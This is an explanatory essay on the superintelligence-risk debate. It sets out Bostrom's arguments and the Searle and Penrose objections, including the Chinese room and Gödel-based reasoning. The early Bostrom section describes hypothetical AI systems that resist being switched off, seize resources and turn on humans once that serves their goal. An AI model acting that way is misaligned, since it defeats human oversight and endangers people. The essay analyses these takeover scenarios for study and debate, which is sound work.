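# Objections from consciousness and understanding to the risk of superintelligence: Searle, Penrose and the replies

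## Bostrom's warning and the terms of the dispute

A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every cognitive task, whether or not it is conscious. Some philosophers and computer scientists think that building one would create an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Others reject this worry because they hold that a computer has no mind. The best known of these objectors are the American philosopher John Searle and the British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose.

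The dispute took its present form in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, in which he warned of machines that escape human control. Searle replied in a review that computers have no motives and so cannot set out to destroy anyone. Penrose had by then argued for 25 years, from a theorem of mathematical logic, that no computation can amount to understanding. Searle and Penrose start from what a computer is, while Bostrom starts from what a very capable machine would do, so each side can easily fail to address the other's argument.

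The worry is much older than the book. In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, warned of a "new danger" that a machine able to think might think better than people do (recounted in Wilks 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted that an "ultraintelligent machine" would design still better machines. It would therefore be the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*).

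### Bostrom's argument

Brundage (2015), reviewing *Superintelligence* for the journal *Futures*, describes a first part on how a superintelligence might arise and a second in which Bostrom argues that the default outcome is likely to be catastrophic. Bostrom had worked out the core of the second part two years before the book, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper on how intelligence relates to motivation.

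Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that shares his concerns, restates the part of his case about ability in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. It argues that programmers are getting steadily better at building machines that plan, by finding and ranking sequences of actions, and machines that do science, by devising and testing predictive models. Both skills are worth money, so people will develop them even if nobody wants a machine with feelings. A program that is good at computer science can also work on its own successor.

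In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI gives two reasons to expect AI to pass the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and earlier programs have already surpassed people at particular tasks. AlphaGo Zero, which began with no knowledge of the board game Go, was better than any human player after three days. This is weak evidence about how fast AI would improve in other fields, because Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, and much of science and politics does not. It is better evidence that human skill is not a natural limit.

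None of this depends on when advanced AI arrives. In a 2013 survey of the most cited AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human professions by 2050. Bostrom thought the respondents gave too little weight to later dates.

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be, meaning a goal the system pursues for its own sake. A brilliant planner's only final goal might be to calculate the digits of pi, or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal like these than one with human values.

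Bostrom rejects many people's first reaction, which is that anything so clever would see how pointless the goal was. He replies that this confuses the ability to plan, which makes the machine powerful, with the ability to grasp moral facts. Even if there are moral facts, and nobody can fully grasp them without being moved to act on them, a machine could plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them. He also allows for a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human "beliefs" or "desires", but which still steers towards a goal. This possibility is relevant to Searle's objection because Searle says machines lack beliefs and desires.

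The thesis is about which machines are possible. It leaves open whether engineers can give a machine the goal they intend, and a goal that is nearly right may still be unsafe. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, explained why in a reply that MIRI reproduces. If a system controls *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* < *n*, it will often push the rest to extreme values, because even a slight gain in the objective outweighs any harm the objective leaves out. For example, a chemical plant controller that is told to maximise output per dollar, using a formula that omits the river, will pick whatever discharge is cheapest.

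Bostrom's other thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents would probably adopt them. A system whose goal lies partly in the future is usually more likely to achieve it if the system still exists then. It therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if its designers gave it no concern for its own survival. For similar reasons, it would seek better algorithms and technology, and more matter, energy and computing power.

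Bostrom argues that a machine could be dangerous even if its goal were modest. He imagines one that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check the count and then to verify its checks, because each test makes it slightly more likely that the job is done. It would continue indefinitely if it had nothing better to do.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who had published the idea earlier, wrote of "basic drives". Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests a felt urge that willpower sometimes resists. He remarked that few would say people have a drive to file their tax returns, though most people with plans have good reason to file them.

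Wilks, a computer scientist and a critic of the book, objects that Bostrom never explains why a superintelligence should keep its goals fixed when people change theirs. But Bostrom does explain this in the 2012 paper. An agent judges a proposed change of goal by its current goals, and by that standard the change nearly always looks bad. For example, a machine that aims to calculate pi will calculate less of it if it drops that goal. Bostrom lists exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a new goal so that others will trust it in a bargain. Wilks also objects that Bostrom gives no reason why the machine's values should be hostile to humans, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on hostility.

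A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi has reason to acquire resources without limit and to remove threats to its project. Human beings are made of usable matter, depend on resources the machine could use, and might try to turn it off. It may cooperate with them while that yields more digits, but Bostrom writes that its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expects more digits from destroying them.

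The two theses describe a possibility and a tendency, but they don't give a probability. Bostrom concedes that the reasoning about resources is strongest for a machine with no serious rivals. A weaker system, or one among equals, may lose more by expanding than it gains. Much therefore depends on the first step of the argument, which concerns how far ahead of everyone else a machine could get. Critics can dispute much of this without raising the question of machine minds.

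### The words in dispute

The objections from consciousness and understanding do raise it, and they rely on a handful of terms whose everyday meanings mislead.

*Consciousness* is subjective experience. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's widely used formula, a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Consciousness* gives the example that there is something it is like to smell a rose but nothing it is like to be a table. The entry also describes the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between felt experience and *access* consciousness, which is the availability of information to a system for reasoning and guiding its actions. Block argues that neither implies the other. Planning requires available information, but the two sides disagree about whether it also requires experience.

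*Intentionality* is the property by which beliefs, desires and words are about something. The belief that Fido is in the garden is about Fido, and so, in a way, are a photograph of him and the name on his collar. Despite the name, intending to do something is only one of many states that have intentionality, along with hoping, fearing, loving and remembering, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality* explains. A state can even be about something that never existed, as when a person admires Sherlock Holmes. Denying that a computer has intentionality is a far bigger claim than it sounds, because it means that nothing in the machine is, for the machine, about anything.

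*Understanding* is grasping what something means or why it is true. A child who has memorised that seven eights are fifty-six can give the right answer, but a child who can lay out seven rows of eight beans and explain the answer also understands it. Searle and Penrose hold that understanding requires consciousness. Many of their critics do not, and some doubt that the question matters much. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, a page in the online supplement to the 2025 book on AI extinction risk *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that ChatGPT performs well on many tasks it never encountered in training, and argues that at some point asking whether it "really understands" becomes a quibble over definitions. Penrose would disagree, because he thinks a lack of understanding must eventually show up in what a machine can do.

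In AI research, an *agent* is usually a system that chooses actions according to their expected results, whether or not it has experiences. A car's navigation system is a very limited agent, since it compares the likely arrival times of several routes and picks the earliest. Russell had this sense in mind when he wrote that the main concern is not "spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions, judged by their expected results. For Searle, real agency requires a conscious mind, so he can deny that a computer has agency without contradicting an engineer who calls it an agent.

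### Two claims in every objection

However they differ in detail, the objections in this family share a form:

1. Computers lack a certain mental property, such as consciousness, intentionality or understanding.
2. A machine without that property cannot endanger humanity in the way Bostrom describes.

Together, these two claims imply that superintelligent computers pose no such danger, but neither is enough alone. The first is a claim in the philosophy of mind, while the second is a prediction about what certain machines will or won't do, so someone could prove the first without giving any reason to believe the second.

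A comparison from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates the gap. Submarines do not swim as people do, but it doesn't follow that they can't cross the Channel, because crossing water doesn't require swimming. Sometimes this kind of inference is valid. A painted dog can't bite because it has no teeth. The form of an objection therefore doesn't tell us whether it is any good. We have to ask how each property contributes to the danger.

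Objectors have given two answers to that. One is that the property supplies motives. On this view, machines have no real desires because they lack it, so they will not turn on us of their own accord, however capable they become. This argument from missing motives is Searle's, and it targets the part of Bostrom's case that deals with goals. Someone who accepts it can still fear what people will do with powerful machines.

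The other answer is that the property provides competence. Machines lack understanding, so they will never be capable enough to overpower us. This is the argument from missing ability, which Penrose's view supports. It challenges Bostrom's first step and need not challenge the rest, since a person may agree that a superintelligence with the wrong goal would be lethal but deny that a computer will ever be one. Wilks comes close to this argument when he says that Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had none of what one would demand of a superintelligence, "such as understanding the texts it processed".

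People often conflate AI's abilities with its motives. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose essay MIRI discusses alongside Searle's review, wrote that with spectacular luck the next thirty years would bring AI with "the intentionality of a lizard". He meant that the machines would remain too limited in ability to worry about, but he also described the fear he was answering in terms of motives, as a fear of machines "intentionally evil to us".

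The argument from missing ability and the argument from missing motives should be considered separately, because different evidence bears on each. If a computer solves a problem that supposedly demanded understanding, that would weaken the argument from missing ability but not the argument from missing motives, since Searle never set a limit on how well a machine might perform. A machine that resisted its operators would count against the argument from missing motives, though a defender could reply that it had only behaved as if it wanted something. MIRI, one of the critics, grants that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule out that a machine would need something like it to plan as well as people do.

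## Searle's Chinese room, 1980 to 1999

Searle worked out his objection to thinking computers more than thirty years before he reviewed Bostrom. He was arguing against the idea, which goes back to Turing, that a machine has a mind if it behaves in the right way.

Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person. The machine does well if the interrogator can't tell which is which. One objection Turing considered was "the argument from consciousness", which he found in a 1949 lecture by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. A machine that only signalled feelings would not count, he said, because that is "an easy contrivance".

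Turing replied that in its extreme form this standard rules out knowing that anyone else thinks, because the only way to be sure that a machine or a person thinks would be to be that machine or person. People avoid the problem by adopting what Turing called the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He also asked what Jefferson would say about a machine that could defend its sonnet. In his example, an examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Teachers use oral exams like this to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it by rote.

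Turing admitted that there is some mystery about consciousness, but he didn't think anyone had to solve it before answering his question. He expected most people to accept his test rather than doubt every mind but their own. Searle took roughly a third position, that we have reason to believe other people are conscious partly because their brains are like ours. On that view, behaving like a person isn't enough to settle whether a machine is conscious.

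### The man in the room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) begins with a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger infer that he didn't. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained a stock description of what happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts concluded that the program understood the story and that it explained how people understand stories. Searle used the term *strong AI* for the underlying view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He did not object to *weak AI*, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

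To test strong AI, Searle imagines doing the computer's job himself. He is locked alone in a room and knows no Chinese, so the characters are meaningless squiggles to him. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another. The rules identify symbols only by shape and tell him which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program and the symbols he hands back answers.

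After a while the person in the room becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and from outside the two sets of answers are equally good. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

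Ten years later, in a *Scientific American* article, *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, he set out the argument as premises and a conclusion. In slightly simplified form:

1. Programs are syntactic: they consist of rules for handling symbols by their form.
2. Minds have semantics: thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax alone is not semantics, and doesn't guarantee it.
4. So running a program is not the same as having a mind, and doesn't guarantee one.

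Most of the dispute is about the third premise. The room is meant to support it, since the man has all the syntax and none of the meaning. Searle thought the premise hardly needed support and called it a logical truth.

Searle's conclusion is about what goes on inside the machine. It sets no limit on what a program can do, because he assumes from the start that the room's answers are perfect. He has to assume this, since a defender of strong AI could blame clumsy answers on the programmers. He wrote in 1980 that a system could have human capacities in some field "without having any intentionality at all". He also dismissed the claim that computers may manage arithmetic but will never fall in love or have a sense of humour, because a programmer can make a machine print "I love you, Suzy" as easily as the answer to a sum, and on his view the machine means neither. Penrose, by contrast, denies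 that a computer could match everything people do.

### The systems reply

The most common reply to Searle is that the whole system understands Chinese, even if the man does not. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. He is like a single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, which nobody expects to understand the language.

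Searle answers by supposing that the man memorises the rules and the symbols, does all the calculations in his head and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside him. He still doesn't understand Chinese, so according to Searle neither does the system.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reprinted Searle's paper with a rebuttal in their anthology *The Mind's I*. When Searle reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in April 1982, he accused them of inventing a quotation. They quoted him as dismissing the rest of the system as "a few slips of paper", but he had written "bits of paper". Dennett apologised there for the misquotation that June, but said that no part of their argument depended on it.

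Dennett complained that either phrase makes the system sound trivial, because a person with some bits of paper seems much like a person alone. A program that could pass any conversational test would be enormous, so a fairer comparison would be a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff. Dennett saw no reason why such a system shouldn't have powers that none of its parts has. He pointed out that a person can enjoy a pizza, but it would be foolish to search the body for the part that enjoys it.

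Searle answered that the whole system, however large, has no more way to attach meaning to the symbols than the man does. He said he had never denied that a whole can have properties its parts lack.

This is a better answer than the story about memorising the rules. That story assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. This doesn't follow, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A man's heart, for example, weighs about 300 grams, and the man weighs far more. But the better answer only applies the third premise to a larger object, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that premise. The systems reply has a matching weakness. Searle said that its defenders insist, without explaining how, that the system understands. He was right that the room's fluent answers can't settle the matter, because the dispute is about whether fluent answers are enough.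 The thought experiment does establish that a program and perfect answers don't *obviously* add up to understanding.

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, in an article published alongside Searle's in 1990, argued that what seems obvious can be wrong. Someone might once have wrongly rejected the theory that light is electromagnetic after shaking a magnet in a dark room and seeing no light. Searle thought the comparison failed because electromagnetic radiation has physical effects, whereas symbols as such have none. He also argued that the meaning of symbols depends on whoever interprets them. In the room, he could decide that the Chinese characters stood for chess moves, while someone looking in through the window could read them as stock-market predictions.

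Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, agreed that a program lying on a shelf does nothing and means nothing. But defenders of strong AI were talking about a program running on a fast machine connected to the world, and he held that this could be enough for meaning. He also denied that people have any deeper kind of meaning in their heads. Few readers will find that last claim easy to accept, but his distinction between a stored program and a running one is fair. A running program is a physical process with physical effects, and we can conclude little about it from the fact that symbols considered in the abstract mean nothing.

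### Robots and simulated brains

The robot reply builds on that connection to the world. If the computer were inside a robot with a television camera and working limbs, it could see hamburgers and pick them up. Its symbols would then be linked to the things they stand for.

Searle imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms and legs, but he doesn't know this and is still matching shapes. He adds that anyone who gives this reply concedes that understanding takes more than symbol manipulation, because they have added causal relations with the outside world.

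The robot reply concedes that running a program isn't enough for understanding, which is a serious problem for strong AI as Searle defines it. It is much less of a problem for the weaker claim that a computer-controlled robot could understand. A defender of that claim can accept all three of Searle's premises and argue that the robot's symbol for "hamburger" gets its meaning from the robot's dealings with hamburgers. The man inside doesn't know what the symbol means, but that counts against this argument only if the robot can't understand anything that he doesn't. The same assumption caused trouble in the systems reply.

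The brain-simulator reply involves a hypothetical program that reproduces every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story. According to the reply, if the machine running this program doesn't understand the story, the speaker can't either.

In another version of the thought experiment, Searle gives the man a set of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to turn, and turning them eventually produces the right Chinese answers. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand them. In his view, the pipes reproduce the pattern of neuron firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states. He compares them to computer simulations of a rainstorm, which don't make anyone wet, and of digestion, which can't digest a pizza.

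In 1990 Searle extended the argument to artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots. He replaced the room with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers, each doing the work of one part of the network. An ordinary computer can carry out any computation that such a network can, one step at a time. Searle argued that if carrying out the computation doesn't make the man in the room understand Chinese, it doesn't make the network understand Chinese either. If he is right, the argument applies to a modern language model as much as to Schank's program.

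Dennett pointed out in 1982 that a running program with the right equipment attached can actually control an oil refinery, not just simulate controlling it. It can also make out payroll cheques or guide nuclear missiles. Dennett called such abilities *control powers*, and reported that Searle had several times conceded in conversation that a computer could in principle duplicate all the control powers of a human brain. Dennett then asked what the brain's other powers were, and where their effects would show up if not in behaviour.

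Searle saw nothing odd in two systems behaving alike when only one has a mind. A steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed, although they work on different principles. He wrote that a robot run by a contraption of beer cans could simulate human behaviour exactly without having any mental states.

Searle's locomotive comparison doesn't quite answer Dennett. An engineer can look inside the locomotives and see the difference, but Searle couldn't say what to look for in a machine, or how anyone could tell from outside that it was missing. Still, he granted that a computer could have every control power, and a missile needs nothing else to reach its target.

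Dennett later distinguished two claims that Searle's readers often confuse. The first is that no program by itself can produce a mind. The second is that no digital computer could be programmed to control the kind of swift, intelligent activity people are capable of. Searle confirmed to Dennett in correspondence that he was making only the first claim.

Dennett rejected the first claim but thought the second might be true, because electronics might never match the brain's speed if molecules inside each neuron do some of its computing. He cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a hundred thousand times as many as the fastest parallel computers of the time. Dennett said he would bet a considerable sum that anything as clever and quick as C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*, had an organic brain controlling it.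 So in the 1980s Searle, the leading critic of machine minds, expected more of machines, at least in principle, than Dennett did, although Dennett was one of strong AI's best-known defenders.

### What a conscious machine would need

Searle believed that machines can think, though he is often remembered for saying they can't. He answered the question "Could a machine think?" with "obviously, yes", because people are such machines. He regarded the brain as a biological machine that causes consciousness much as the stomach causes digestion. If engineers could duplicate what causes consciousness in the brain, he thought, they would produce consciousness too. He left open whether silicon chips or vacuum tubes could do this, and in 1990 he called the question "up for grabs".

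Searle's condition is that any system that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to those with which brains do it. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in June 1990, he corrected the biologist John Maynard Smith, who had taken him to mean that only neurons could be conscious. He wrote that an aeroplane doesn't need feathers, but it does need a bird's ability to overcome gravity. He admitted that the condition was a tautology. He denied that the right program could be enough by itself to cause a mind, whatever it ran on. When critics suggested that AI researchers might one day build devices with the necessary powers, he didn't object, but he said this would no longer be the theory he had set out to refute.

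Searle's favourite example of the brain's causal powers was thirst, because scientists knew something about its causes. The kidneys secrete renin, which leads to the production of angiotensin, and this sets off neurons in the hypothalamus, a region of the brain. A programmer could simulate the sequence and have the computer print "Boy, am I thirsty!" at the end. Searle thought it absurd to conclude that the computer was thirsty. He made the same point with a machine built of beer cans, in which a can pops up at the end with "I am thirsty" written on it.

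The thirst example matters for the argument from missing motives, because thirst is a desire and understanding Chinese is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that a robot might have the consciousness, desires and beliefs of a dog without understanding any human language. Searle therefore needs a separate reason to think computers have no desires. He says a person could go through the steps of the thirst program without feeling thirsty, just as they could follow the Chinese rules without understanding Chinese. This suggests that the program alone isn't enough for thirst. But a computer is also a physical machine, and Searle has already said that a machine with the right physical powers could be conscious.

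Maynard Smith pressed Searle on what those powers depend on, if neither the material of the units nor their arrangement matters. Searle had no detailed answer and thought it would have to come from neurobiology. By 1999 he was saying that he could no more prove that a computer isn't conscious than that his chair isn't, though he ruled out both ideas on biological grounds. His confidence that existing computers have no desires therefore rests on a judgement about biology, which the Chinese room can't establish. That judgement may well be right, but it is less secure than the "logical truth" he claimed for his third premise.

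### Is computation real?

In a March 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association in Los Angeles, Searle criticised his own earlier work. In 1980 he had assumed that computers manipulate symbols according to rules. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, argued that even this is true only from somebody's point of view.

Searle argues that computation is *observer-relative*, meaning that it depends on how conscious beings treat a thing. A piece of paper, for example, is a banknote only if conscious beings treat it as one, whereas a mountain has its mass whatever anyone thinks about it.

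Computer scientists define computation as the manipulation of symbols, such as 0s and 1s. A computer physically contains changing voltages rather than 0s and 1s, and engineers have decided to count one voltage as 0 and another as 1. They could have used something other than voltages, and the philosopher Ned Block had described logic gates that use cats, mice and cheese. Nothing in the physics makes a voltage or a cat a symbol, so somebody has to assign it that role.

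Searle presented this as a different argument from the Chinese room. In 1980 he had argued that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax, and now he was arguing that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. He concluded that the claim that the brain is a digital computer has no clear sense, and so isn't even false. He said that on the textbook definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the structure of the program.

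The wall example is the least convincing part of Searle's argument. He thought that a stricter definition of computation, requiring the right causal relations between a program's states, could probably exclude it. Maynard Smith similarly objected that a thing isn't a computer just because a computer can describe it. A digestive tract can't be used to simulate an aeroplane, for example, even though a computer can simulate digestion.

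Searle's deeper claim, that syntax depends on an observer, doesn't rest on the example of the wall. He infers it from the premise that syntax is not part of physics. In *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, the philosopher John Preston argues that this doesn't follow. Pumping blood may not be a property that physicists would recognise, yet a heart pumps blood whether or not anyone treats it as doing so. Likewise, there is an objective answer to whether a device is computing and what it is computing.

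Preston keeps part of Searle's view. He agrees that computation is not an intrinsic property of machines, in the sense that somebody must at some point have assigned 0 and 1 to the machine's states, and could just as well have assigned them the other way round. He compares this with currency, where whether a piece of paper is money depends on what a central bank once did, and it remains money even if its holder thinks otherwise.

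Preston's version seems more accurate, since a laptop keeps computing after everyone leaves the office. Neither version implies that machines are less capable. Money is observer-relative too, and people can still go bankrupt. Searle says that the hardware causes a computer to go through its steps, and a circuit that opens a valve will open it however people describe the circuit.

### The review of Kurzweil

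Searle wrote in 1982 that a calculator that beats the best mathematician is no more threatening than a steam shovel that beats the best human digger. In his 1990 letter he agreed that people should in principle be able to build computers that exceed them in many activities. In April 1999, in *The New York Review of Books*, he responded to *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book of predictions about machines that outdo people.

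Kurzweil projected the steady doubling of computer power far into the future, and expected a new technology to take over when silicon chips reached their limits in about 2020. He predicted that computers would soon be vastly more intelligent than people, and that within a few decades sensible people would have their brains scanned and move into better hardware. "We will be software, not hardware," he wrote. He expected that the machines would say they were conscious and that people would eventually believe them.

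Searle assumed for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil said they would, but he called these successes irrelevant to his questions about consciousness and cognition. A machine can print "I am conscious" without being conscious, and anyone who plans to upload their mind to a computer should wonder whether they would experience anything there.

Kurzweil argued that doctors could replace the brain piece by piece and preserve the mind throughout, since they already replace parts of the nervous system with devices, such as cochlear implants, that do more than simulate. Searle replied that this gives up the book's main thesis, because an implant works through its physical effects on the nervous system, and its success is therefore not evidence that computation alone matters. He repeated that he had no objection in principle to an artificial brain. But he said faster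 chips would not bring researchers closer to building one. They would first have to find out how the brain causes consciousness and then build something that does it equally well, as others had done with the artificial heart.

Searle also accused Kurzweil of using "intelligence" in two senses. In the psychological sense, Searle is more intelligent than his dog because he has mental processes that the dog lacks and can use them to solve more problems. He held that a computer has no mental life and therefore no intelligence in this sense. In the observer-relative sense, a machine is more intelligent than a person if it produces better results, and Searle accepted that this was true of pocket calculators and of chess computers such as IBM's Deep Blue. Bostrom uses the word to mean skill at prediction and planning, which is much closer to the second sense, so someone could agree with everything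 Searle says about the first and still expect machines to plan better than people.

Kurzweil replied in The New York Review of Books that Searle had attacked a "distorted caricature" of his book. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) also wrote to the editor. In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil*, he saw in the Chinese room a wide gap between the intuitions of traditional Western philosophy and the new sciences of mind. Neither Kurzweil's book nor Searle's review treated superior machines as a threat. Kurzweil foresaw no conflict between people and machines because he expected people to become machines. Searle mainly worried that these people would no longer be conscious.

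## Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem, 1989 to 1996

Searle allowed that a computer might do everything a person can do and still have no mind. Roger Penrose thinks people can do some things that no computer can. He argued for this in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), starting from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

Penrose learned the details of Gödel's theorem in a logic course he sat in on as a graduate student at Cambridge in 1952 or 1953. In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) recalled that until then his view had probably been close to what Searle later called strong AI. It had bothered him that some mathematical truths might lie beyond human reason. He welcomed the theorem because he took it to show that people can always get beyond a system of rules if they have reason to trust it. He concluded that human understanding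 must be more than computation.

### What Gödel proved

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, stated so precisely that a computer can check any proof in it. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *complete* if it always proves one or the other. Gödel proved that no consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic is complete.

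Gödel constructed a formula that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system proved this formula, the formula would be false. So if the system proves only truths, it cannot prove the formula, and the formula is therefore true. Nearly all the work in Gödel's paper goes into showing that a formula about whole numbers can refer to its own provability in this way, and that the reasoning does not rely on a trick, as most people first suspect.

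Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove the formula expressing its own consistency, though a stronger system often can. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of second-order arithmetic, which proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent but can't prove the same about itself. Third-order arithmetic proves that second-order arithmetic is consistent but can't prove its own consistency, and so on without end. Anyone who trusts a system therefore has grounds for believing at least one thing the system can't prove, namely that it is consistent.

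### Lucas's machine and Gödel's either-or

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used the theorem to argue against mechanism, the view that minds can be explained as machines. He reasoned that a machine has finitely many parts and types of operation, so someone could write its starting assumptions as axioms and its operations as rules. Whatever the machine produces as true would then be a theorem of the resulting formal system. That system has a Gödel formula, which the machine can't produce as true but a person can see is true. Lucas concluded that the machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind.

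Turing had considered this kind of objection in 1950. He replied that a person who outwits one machine in this way has scored only a "petty triumph", since another machine might give the right answer. Lucas thought this missed the point, because he was asking only whether minds and machines are the same, not whether minds are superior. He described a game in which the mechanist must put forward one definite machine as a model of the mind. Lucas then finds its Gödel formula. If the mechanist adds that formula to the machine's axioms, that makes a different machine with a new Gödel formula. Adding a rule that generates an endless series of such formulas doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a Gödel formula too.

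Lucas expected people to build machines that outdo human minds in nearly all respects, and he conceded that the question on which they fail is a niggling one. Since a superintelligence need only excel at nearly every cognitive task, a machine whose only weakness was its own Gödel formula could easily be one. Lucas also considered Turing's suggestion that a sufficiently complex machine might begin to have ideas of its own. If it could answer the Gödel question, Lucas wrote, it "would cease to be a machine, within the meaning of the act". This protects his thesis by reclassifying the counterexample, but it doesn't reassure anyone who fears what engineers might build, because that fear doesn't depend on whether the result is called a machine.

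The weak point in Lucas's argument is that a person can't declare a machine's Gödel formula true without first knowing that the machine is consistent. An inconsistent machine proves everything, including its own Gödel formula, which makes the formula false. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that human beings might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they withdraw when they notice them, and that we can in a sense decide to be consistent. But people can decide to remove their contradictions without knowing whether any remain.

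Gödel had been more cautious. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even in pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human mathematician could ever solve, or both. He called this conclusion a "mathematically established fact".

Koellner explains the reasoning by supposing that some machine produces exactly the statements that an idealised human mathematician could prove, and that all of them are true. By Gödel's theorem, there is at least one truth of arithmetic that the machine does not produce, so the mathematician cannot prove it either. The only way to avoid this limit on human reason is to deny that such a machine exists.

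Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine, but he didn't think he could prove it. He accepted that the mind might be a machine "unable to completely understand its own functioning", which would mistake this inability for inexhaustibility. Lucas's argument does not rule out this possibility, and Penrose must rule it out for his own argument to succeed.

### The argument about halting

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose used a version of Gödel's theorem that goes back to Turing and concerns whether computations ever stop. Some computations obviously never stop, such as a search for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers. Other cases are much harder to settle. A search for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem also never stops, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it.

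Suppose that *A* is a procedure containing every method mathematicians have for showing that a computation never halts. Penrose assumes that *A* is *sound*, meaning that it never delivers a false result. His argument then goes as follows:

1. List all the computations that act on a single whole number, and number them. C<sub>q</sub>(n) is computation number q acting on the number n.
2. Give *A* the numbers q and n. If A(q,n) halts, this is the signal that C<sub>q</sub>(n) never halts. Because *A* is sound, the signal is always right. *A* may run on without ever giving a signal, even in some cases where C<sub>q</sub>(n) does go on for ever.
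3. Consider only the cases where q equals n. A(n,n) depends on just one number, so it must be somewhere on the list. Call its position k. Then A(n,n) is the same computation as C<sub>k</sub>(n).
4. Now let n equal k. A(k,k) is the same computation as C<sub>k</sub>(k).
5. Suppose that C<sub>k</sub>(k) halts. Then A(k,k) halts, since it is the same computation. But when A(k,k) halts, this signals that C<sub>k</sub>(k) never halts. The supposition contradicts itself, so C<sub>k</sub>(k) never halts.
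6. It follows that A(k,k) never halts either. So *A* never gives the signal for C<sub>k</sub>(k).

We have apparently established that C<sub>k</sub>(k) runs for ever, but *A* can't establish this. So *A* doesn't contain all our methods. Since *A* could have been any sound procedure, Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not find truths by using a "knowably sound algorithm".

The mathematics is correct, and the word "knowably" is essential. Step 5 depends on the soundness of *A*. If *A* sometimes gives false signals, A(k,k) might halt, and then C<sub>k</sub>(k) would halt too. The steps therefore prove only that *if A is sound*, C<sub>k</sub>(k) never halts. A computer can prove that conditional as well as we can. To go beyond *A* and conclude outright that C<sub>k</sub>(k) never halts, we have to know that *A* is sound.

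Someone who believes machines can think is then left with two possible replies. Our reasoning might follow a procedure that is not perfectly sound, or one that is sound but that we could never know to be sound.

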